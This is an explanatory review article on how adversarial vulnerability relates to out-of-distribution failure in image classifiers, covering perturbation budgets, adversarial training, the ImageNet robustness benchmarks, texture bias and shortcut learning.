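# The relationship between adversarial vulnerability and out-of-distribution failure in deep neural networks

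## What is an adversarial failure, and what is an out-of-distribution failure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "pneumonia". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple mathematical operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled pictures. These networks are often very accurate on new pictures of the same sort, but they also make two kinds of mistake that people seldom make. In an adversarial failure, someone changes a picture so slightly that a person sees no relevant difference, but the network's answer goes from right to wrong. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) failure, the network misclassifies an unaltered picture from conditions that the training pictures did not cover, such as a street in fog, a scan from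 another hospital's scanner or a cow on a beach.

Researchers have mostly studied the two failures separately, as Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues observe in *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024). Researchers disagree about whether the failures share a cause, and their disagreement is hard to follow without exact definitions because several of the terms look like synonyms but have different meanings.

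### The training distribution

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each one is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as a partition of this space into regions, each with one label. The decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet.

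Training needs a loss function, a score that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Ideally the weights would minimise the average loss over every picture the task could involve, weighted by how often each occurs. These frequencies form the training distribution, usually written 𝒟. Developers have only a sample from 𝒟, so standard training minimises the average loss on that sample. To check the result, they measure accuracy on a random part of the sample that they held back from training. This figure, called the clean accuracy, is good evidence of how the network will perform on new pictures from 𝒟, but little evidence of how it will perform on pictures from elsewhere.

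*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a toy experiment. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could separate them by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. Each works well on held-back pictures from the same source, so high accuracy on those pictures doesn't show which one the network uses. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict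 pneumonia because rates of the disease differed between hospitals.

Standard training does not favour the shape rule. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any available signal that predicts the label, with no preference for features such as a tail or a pair of ears.

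### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt a wide definition, on which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Most experiments use a narrower one. The attacker starts from a picture x with correct label y and looks for a change δ such that the classifier f gets x + δ wrong while the size of δ stays within a perturbation budget ε:

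$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The subscript p determines how the size of δ is measured, and therefore which changes count as small. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10 the most common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels, about 3 per cent of the range. If all 3,072 values move that far, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could make that same change, or could instead move three colour values from zero to full and leave the rest alone, which the ℓ∞ budget would forbid.

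To find an adversarial example, an attack program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and the program changes each value slightly in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step many times. Whenever a step takes the picture outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside.

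Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which no change within the budget produces an error. Researchers cannot test every change within the budget, so they run several strong attacks and count the pictures the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed where the known ones failed. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network in their study has a clean accuracy of 94.78 per cent and a robust accuracy of zero.

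The budget is a rough stand-in for "no relevant change". Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers will not mind. No small ε covers these changes. But the budget makes the problem precise enough to measure and to train against.

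The standard defence, adversarial training, builds the attacker into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem over the weights θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ to each picture that makes the loss L as large as possible. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If δ is fixed at zero, the formula reduces to standard training. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current weights and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, so the attack changes as the network does.

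The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46 per cent accuracy against an iterative attack with full access to the network. Defences have improved since, but Salvatore and colleagues still judge neural networks far less robust than human vision. The training objective also protects only against perturbations within the chosen budget, and it does not account for changes such as fog.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

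A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the test data. The simplest kind is a common corruption, which degrades a photograph of a familiar sort. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C as a standard test for this kind of shift. It applies fifteen types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five strengths, to test photographs from the large dataset ImageNet.

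In the second kind, the image may be perfectly sharp, but the object appears in a form that was rare or absent in the training data, such as a cartoon of a dog, a chair lying on its side, or a dog of an unusual breed.

The third kind breaks a link between object and context. The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset whose training pictures mostly show each type of bird against a matching background. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses it to introduce the problem that networks do poorly on the groups of pictures where bird and background do not match. In a cleaner toy version from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, while the test pictures mix shapes and colours freely.

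A formal account by Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, makes the difference exact. They treat a picture as the product of attributes, such as shape, colour or hospital, and assume that the way attributes produce pictures stays the same while the frequencies of the attributes change. With a label y and one other attribute a, the frequencies factor as

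$$p(y,a)=p(y\mid a)\,p(a).$$

If red objects are rare or absent in training and common in the test, p(a) has changed. Corruptions such as blur also change p(a), if we count blur as an attribute whose value in training was nearly always "none". If colour predicted shape in training and no longer does, p(y | a) has changed, even though every colour and shape is familiar. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) calls the first kind of change a diversity shift, which introduces patterns unseen in training, and the second a correlation shift, which changes how familiar patterns go together.

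Confusingly, much of the literature on OOD detection uses "out-of-distribution" to describe objects from classes the network was not trained on, which Karunanayake and colleagues call a semantic shift. A network with no label for "zebra" cannot classify a zebra correctly. At best, it can flag the picture as unknown. Accuracy under a shift is defined only when the correct label is one the network can output, so the comparison with adversarial failure is limited to those cases.

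### An average and a worst case

Write Q for the shifted distribution. The two quantities are then

$$\text{OOD accuracy}=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\big].$$

OOD accuracy is a classifier's average accuracy on pictures that come from a new source and are chosen independently of the classifier. Robust accuracy uses pictures from the original source and measures accuracy under the worst-case perturbation of each one, which depends on the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich draw this contrast between average-case and worst-case performance, but their formula for the adversarial side puts the minimum over δ outside the probability. Read literally, the formula allows the attacker only one perturbation for all pictures, whereas the usual measure allows a different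 one for each.

A network can be far more accurate under random perturbations than under worst-case ones. Suppose that around every test picture, one allowed perturbation in a million causes an error. Accuracy under random perturbations would be 99.9999 per cent, but an attacker who can find the bad ones would reduce robust accuracy to zero. Real networks behave somewhat like this. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that random noise must have very large variance to fool most networks, while a tiny perturbation in the right direction can fool them on virtually any picture. Conversely, perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would not guarantee any accuracy in thick fog, which changes most colour values by much more than eight levels.

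### Non-robust features and spurious features

Both failures can be informally explained by saying that the network relies on the wrong features, but a feature can be wrong by being non-robust or by being spurious. A useful feature is, roughly, any function of the picture that correlates with the correct label. It is non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation. It is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data without determining it, as a background does. The opposite of a spurious feature is a core feature. For example, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives fur as a core feature of an otter because the fur is part of the animal.

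A feature could conceivably be broken by a tiny perturbation, by a natural shift, by both, or by neither. The entries below illustrate these cases and are not measurements.

| | Survives the natural shift | Breaks under the natural shift |
|---|---|---|
| Survives a tiny perturbation | Overall shape of the object | Background |
| Breaks under a tiny perturbation | Fine texture that persists across settings | Fine texture that blur destroys |

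An adversarial perturbation with a budget of 8/255 is too small to turn grass into sand, but a single photograph of a cow on a beach is enough to make the background misleading. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, base their argument on spurious features like this one, which small perturbations cannot easily change. They add that these may not be the features earlier authors had in mind when they blamed adversarial vulnerability on "spurious correlations", a term those authors used for patterns too faint to see. Other features are fine details that stay with the object in any setting, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that networks learn features that respond to small, highly predictive parts of the real object, including whiskers or a dog's nose, and that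 attacks can exploit these features.

Which column a feature belongs in depends on the shift. Heavy blur, for example, would also remove the whiskers but would leave a green field green. A feature can break under a natural shift without being spurious. An otter's fur is a core feature, yet blur removes it. The rows similarly depend on the norm and on ε.

Experiments can show how the features of real networks are distributed across the table. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) note that sensitivity to tiny adversarial changes does not by itself imply sensitivity to other shifts. They tested this on five medical datasets by training networks on images in which only non-robust features matched the labels, then measuring accuracy on corrupted test images. Accuracy fell to slightly above chance on most of the datasets but stayed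 high on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays. This suggests that non-robust features often, but not always, break under corruption.

The table also classifies features, not attacks. Some adversarial examples may exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than any useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls this an adversarial bug.

### What "one cause" could mean

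The claim that the two failures have one cause can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The claim that adversarial and out-of-distribution failures are related can mean that the same features cause both. On this view, networks rely on patterns that attackers can flip and that natural shifts also destroy, such as the fine texture that blur removes. A network that didn't rely on such patterns should then be less prone to both failures. This view has difficulty explaining failures caused by changes in background, since tiny perturbations barely affect backgrounds.

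The claim that the two failures are related can also be a claim about geometry. Every classifier has an error set, the set of all inputs that it gets wrong. If adding random noise to a picture occasionally produces an input in that set, the set cannot be far from the picture, and an attacker only has to find its nearest point. This argument doesn't depend on which patterns the network uses. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer, Ford and colleagues, 2019) defends a version of it and calls adversarial examples and errors on corrupted images "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". The argument is easiest to make for random noise, which spreads out in every direction around the original picture. A cartoon or a new background is a single large move away from the original, so it is much less clear that the argument applies.

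A third version of the claim is that whatever fixes one failure should help with the other. Gilmer and colleagues also expect this, writing that progress against attacks and progress against corruptions "should go hand in hand". This version matters most to people who build classifiers, but it is only loosely related to the other two. More varied training data might reduce both failures even if their causes were unrelated. Two failures with a common cause might still respond differently to adversarial training, which works only within its perturbation budget. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely on backgrounds more than ordinary ones do, while Wang and colleagues derived conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features.

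## How do classifiers degrade when test images differ from training images?

Most measurements of out-of-distribution failure start from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Researchers test these networks on pictures of the same classes that differ in some known way from the training photographs. Four test sets are widely used. ImageNet-C adds corruptions, ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process, ImageNet-R replaces photographs with drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-A collects photographs that a particular network got wrong. Nearly all the scores below are for networks from 2012 to about 2021. Training methods have changed a great deal since then, so these scores don't show what current networks can do.

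### Corrupted photographs

Most of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C imitate the effects of physical causes, such as low light (Gaussian noise), a moving camera (motion blur), and an iced-over lens (frost). Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because training on one corruption may not help with others. Earlier researchers had found, for instance, that training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types.

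Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If E is the error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

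If AlexNet misclassifies 80 per cent of foggy pictures, averaged over the five severities, and a newer network misclassifies 60 per cent, the newer network's corruption error for fog is 60/80, or 75 per cent. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over all fifteen corruptions. An mCE of 75 per cent therefore means that a network makes, on average, three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassifies 75 per cent of the pictures.

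A network can get a low mCE simply by being more accurate on everything. To separate this from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative version, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
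|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became the standard subject of these experiments, makes about 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures but 77 per cent as many on corrupted ones. Its relative score is above 100 because corruption adds slightly more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet. This comparison favors AlexNet somewhat, since a network that already misclassifies 43.5 per cent of clean pictures has less accuracy to lose. Still, several years of progress on clean pictures had done little to protect networks against corruption. The lower rows are more encouraging, because DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean pictures yet makes fewer errors on corrupted ones.

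Much gentler changes can also alter a network's prediction. In a companion test, Hendrycks and Dietterich gradually changed the scale of a picture over a series of frames. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, classified neighbouring frames differently 15.6 per cent of the time, although no attacker had chosen the changes.

### A new test set made the old way

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied a case where, unlike with fog or blur, there was no obvious reason for accuracy to fall. They built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 photographs, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Paid online workers then selected the photographs that showed a given class from grids of 48 candidates, using instructions adapted from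 the original ones.

The tested networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate network dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent. Chance cannot explain these drops, because the uncertainty with a sample of 10,000 images is only about one percentage point.

An obvious suspect was overfitting to the old test set, on which researchers had been comparing and tuning their networks for almost a decade. In that case the newest networks, which came out of the most tuning, should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and their accuracies lay close to a straight line,

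$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2,$$

so each point gained on the old set was worth slightly more than a point on the new one.

That left a difference between the pictures themselves, and Recht and colleagues traced it to the workers' choices. Some photographs of a class get picked by nearly everyone and others by only some workers. The share of workers who pick a photograph is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all correctly labelled. When the average selection frequency was 0.73, close to the 0.71 of the original pictures, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. At 0.85 it was 3.2 points lower, and at 0.93 it was 2.1 points *higher*. This spread of 14 points is about as wide as the spread between all the convolutional networks after AlexNet that they tested. (A convolutional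 network, or CNN, applies the same small filters at every position in the picture.)

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) remeasured the selection frequencies used to match ImageNetV2 to ImageNet and corrected for a statistical bias in the matching. This left only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained. Such a bias can arise because, with only ten or so votes per photograph, some photographs get a high score by luck, so a set chosen for its scores may be harder than the scores indicate. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder photographs, which makes it weak evidence that networks are fragile. The linear relationship between models' accuracies on the two test sets has proved more useful.

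### Effective robustness

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why such a line might appear. Give each picture a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy on the set is

$$\alpha=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

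For two test sets with different μ and σ, the transformed accuracies Φ⁻¹(α) of all networks then fall on one straight line. The new images are harder for every network, and a network's position on the line depends only on its general skill. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not the true explanation, but it suggests that a robust network would have accuracy above the line.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this into a definition. Let β(x) be the accuracy on the shifted pictures that one would predict for an ordinary network with clean accuracy x. The effective robustness of a network f is the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy:

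$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

As an example, take the ImageNetV2 line as β, and imagine two networks. The first has a clean accuracy of 80 per cent and scores 68.6 per cent on the new pictures. The line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6, so its effective robustness is zero. The second has a clean accuracy of 76 per cent and scores 67 per cent on the new pictures, where the line predicts 64.2. Its effective robustness is 2.8 points, even though the first network does better on both test sets. (Taori and colleagues rescale accuracies before fitting the line, so their own values would differ a little.)

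A training method can increase effective robustness while making a classifier worse. Suppose a method lowers a network's accuracy from 76 to 60 per cent on clean pictures and from 64.2 to 50 per cent on shifted ones. The line predicts 46.4 per cent on shifted pictures for a network with 60 per cent clean accuracy, so the method has produced 3.6 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted pictures. A useful method should raise both measures.

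Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, and few were more accurate on ImageNetV2 than the linear trend predicted from their ImageNet accuracy. The main exceptions had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and even these beat the trend by only a percentage point or two. More images of the same kind don't seem to lift networks above the trend. When the researchers trained networks on fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the trend.

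### Drawings, toys and sculptures

ImageNet's creators originally instructed workers to choose photographs and avoid paintings and drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected the kinds of pictures those instructions excluded. Their test set, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and sculptures. They found candidates with searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Online workers removed the wrong ones, and graduate students then checked the rest.

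On the 200 ImageNet classes covered by ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9 per cent of ordinary photographs and 63.9 per cent of renditions such as paintings and cartoons. The larger ResNet-152 misclassified 58.7 per cent of the renditions. The gap between photographs and renditions is far larger than the gap on ImageNetV2. Slightly harder images can hardly explain it, since the materials and surfaces in the renditions are unlike those in the training set.

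Whether ImageNet-R is out-of-distribution depends on the training data. Prior training on about a billion Instagram pictures cut one large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5 to 24.2 per cent in the study. But Instagram has many drawings and other renditions, so the network may have already trained on many similar images. Hendrycks and colleagues could not determine this without examining the Instagram pictures.

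Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, examined how three older networks internally process the renditions in ImageNet-R. For each class, they recorded how often each connection between two neurons made an unusually large contribution, then measured how much these records differed between classes. In ResNet-50, the average difference was 0.227 for ordinary photographs and 0.078 for ImageNet-R. The classes are therefore less distinct inside the network as well as in its answers, although this difference is only a diagnostic and does not measure accuracy.

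### Photographs chosen because a network failed on them

ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that fooled ResNet-50. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of labelled photographs from Flickr, the nature website iNaturalist and other sources. Two versions of ResNet-50 each classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15 per cent. They also limited each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to fifteen photographs. Graduate students then picked clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

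For dragonflies, this process started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80. The whole set has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes.

The title "Natural Adversarial Examples" stretches the usual meaning of "adversarial example", since the images in the paper's dataset, ImageNet-A, were selected rather than perturbed. ImageNet-A therefore falls between an out-of-distribution test and an adversarial attack. Its images are natural, as in many out-of-distribution tests, but they were chosen because a classifier got them wrong, so the dataset depends on a classifier's mistakes, as an attack does.

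A newly trained ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering classified 2.17 per cent of the photographs correctly. Ordinary networks score about 90 per cent or more on normal ImageNet pictures of these classes, and random guessing would give 0.5 per cent. DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, which have quite different designs, did no better, scoring 2.16 per cent and 2.11 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated their graduate students' accuracy at about 90 per cent.

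If networks made mistakes independently, a network that is right nine times out of ten should have classified most of these photographs correctly. Its failure means that networks share many of their mistakes, so the errors cannot be quirks of one set of weights. Why they do is less clear. The networks may have learned the same misleading cues from the same training pictures, or the photographs may be hard, with small objects, odd poses and clutter. The students' scores show that people can classify the pictures, but the pictures may still be harder than average. A different start in training did not prevent the failure, since a ResNet-50 that learned to recognise types of places before training on ImageNet scored 1.56 per cent.

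The drop is so large mostly because of how the images were selected. ResNet-50 and networks that resemble it must score very low on a set that excludes everything ResNet-50 gets right. The filter removed about 89 per cent of the dragonfly photographs, so ResNet-50 had at least some success with those. A score of 2 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate how often a network would fail on unfiltered photographs from Flickr or iNaturalist.

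Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against clean accuracy and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Networks below the bend scored close to chance, while above it each extra point of clean accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Among later designs, Hendrycks and colleagues reported ImageNet-A accuracy of 22.4 per cent for Res2Net-152 and 28.2 per cent for DeiT-base, a vision transformer, which does not use convolutions. On ImageNetV2, whose images were not selected because a network misclassified them, the initial drop in accuracy was much smaller, but later networks closed the gap more slowly.

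### Do gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to natural shifts?

Taori and colleagues found little sign that networks that do well on ImageNet-C also do well on natural shifts. Such a link would be useful because a program can corrupt any photograph in moments, whereas ImageNet-R took many hours of human work. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). Some single corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors. But networks trained on blurred or brightened pictures gained little on new datasets, so the correlation does not seem to be causal.

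*The Many Faces of Robustness* replies to an earlier version of the same work and reaches the opposite conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. Style transfer repaints each picture in the style of a painting. AugMix blends the results of simple edits, such as shifting the picture or reducing its range of colours. The table combines their results with those for ImageNet-A. The storefront column comes from a separate test, in which networks trained to recognise types of business from North American street photographs had to classify storefronts in France.

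| ResNet-50 trained with | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Error on French storefronts (%) | Error on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special augmentation | 63.9 | 56.7 | 97.8 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 59.3 | 97.7 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 55.4 | 96.2 |

Augmentation clearly helped with the renditions. DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through a randomly damaged image-processing network. Combined with AugMix, it cut the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2 per cent and left the clean error almost unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photographs that were already blurry, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too. On the French storefronts, however, augmentation made almost no difference, and error was about twice as high as in North America with every method. Augmentation also made almost no difference in a test on clothes, in which the size, viewpoint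 and visibility of the garments changed.

The two groups disagree more about which natural shifts to treat as typical than about the numbers. Taori and colleagues also examined ImageNet-R and report that combining DeepAugment with AugMix gives 11.2 points of effective robustness there. Together, the results suggest that gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to natural shifts that also change fine detail, such as real blur and drawings, but mostly not to shifts that change the content of the scene, such as a change to French architecture.

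### Texture, shape and local detail

A common explanation for this pattern is that networks classify objects by surface texture, whereas people go by shape. The main evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes. For a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant". People and networks sorted the pictures into sixteen everyday categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1 per cent of the time.

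Texture is often enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that only combines evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches, so it cannot use an object's overall shape. Its top five guesses still included the right class for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. They then made a version of ImageNet in which every picture has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. The small-patch network scored only 10.0 per cent when trained and tested on this version. A normal ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture in 81 per cent of the conflict pictures. It also coped better than the standard network with every type of distortion they tried except blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that training on ordinary and repainted pictures together lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3 per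 cent.

Training on repainted pictures makes texture useless and also exposes the network to a much wider variety of images, so either effect could make it more robust. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) separates the two by training networks on edge maps, which keep an object's contours and discard its texture. These networks relied more on shape but did not consistently do better on corrupted pictures, so the variety of images probably contributes more to robustness than attention to shape does.

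The texture experiment itself has also drawn criticism. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture in the conflict pictures covers the background as well as the object, which gives networks far more texture than shape. The "texture" also contains colours and pieces of contour, and the human participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

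Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy after they smoothed away texture, and 83 per cent after they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 per cent, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65 per cent. Much of the weakness therefore comes from how developers train networks rather than from the basic design.

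These numbers are also limited because the smoothing filter removes only about half of the texture by the paper's own measures, and most of the test images were ones a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Shuffling tiles creates false edges at every border, so some of the loss in performance may not come from missing shape. Even so, the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, an older ResNet-50 depends mainly on small-scale detail, whether that detail counts as texture or local shape, and rearranging the object's larger layout reduces its performance only slightly.

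### Shortcut learning

In their paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues treat reliance on texture as one case of a wider problem. They sort the rules a network might learn by how far each one generalises. Some rules work only on the training images. Others also work on new images from the same source, and a few of these still work when the source changes, as the developer intended. A shortcut works on new images from the same source but fails when the source changes, like the position-based rule the network learned for stars and moons.

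Standard training does little to discourage shortcuts. Once a network achieves a low loss on cow pictures by detecting grass, the usual loss function does little to make it learn more about cows. Larger datasets do not reliably solve this, because the cows in them also tend to stand on grass.

Shortcut learning can easily become a circular explanation. If a shortcut is defined as a rule that fails under a shift, then "the network failed because it used a shortcut" is not an explanation until someone identifies the cue. Researchers have plausible candidates for some failures. After looking through tens of thousands of photographs for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that networks associate feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails. These are impressions from looking at mistakes, and a test that changed only the background would be stronger evidence. The studies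 above identify no comparable cue for the unexplained part of the ImageNetV2 drop.

Geirhos and colleagues also attribute adversarial examples at least partly to shortcut learning, because the attacker's invisible changes alter patterns that the network has learned to use as strong predictors. If so, an attack and a beach background cause the same sort of mistake. The argument depends on whether the patterns that attackers change predict the labels of natural images.

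## Do adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in the data?

Suppose an attacker adds what looks to a person like faint noise to a photograph of a dog, and a network then classifies it as a cat. The noise may push the image into a region of pixel space where the network's outputs are more or less arbitrary and have nothing to do with cats. Or it may contain a pattern that also occurs in real photographs of cats, which the network learned to use because it helps to recognise them. Better training might remove the first kind of error, but removing the second could make the network less accurate on ordinary photographs, because it would no longer use a pattern that helps to classify them.

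Ilyas and colleagues designed a set of experiments to tell these possibilities apart, and concluded that standard attacks do exploit real patterns.

### Usefulness with and without an attacker

Their definitions cover tasks with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number. To make features comparable, Ilyas and colleagues rescale each one so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training distribution 𝒟. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

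$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho .$$

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature points to the correct label, so its average measures how well the feature predicts. A feature is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

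Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so under attack it points to the wrong label on average.

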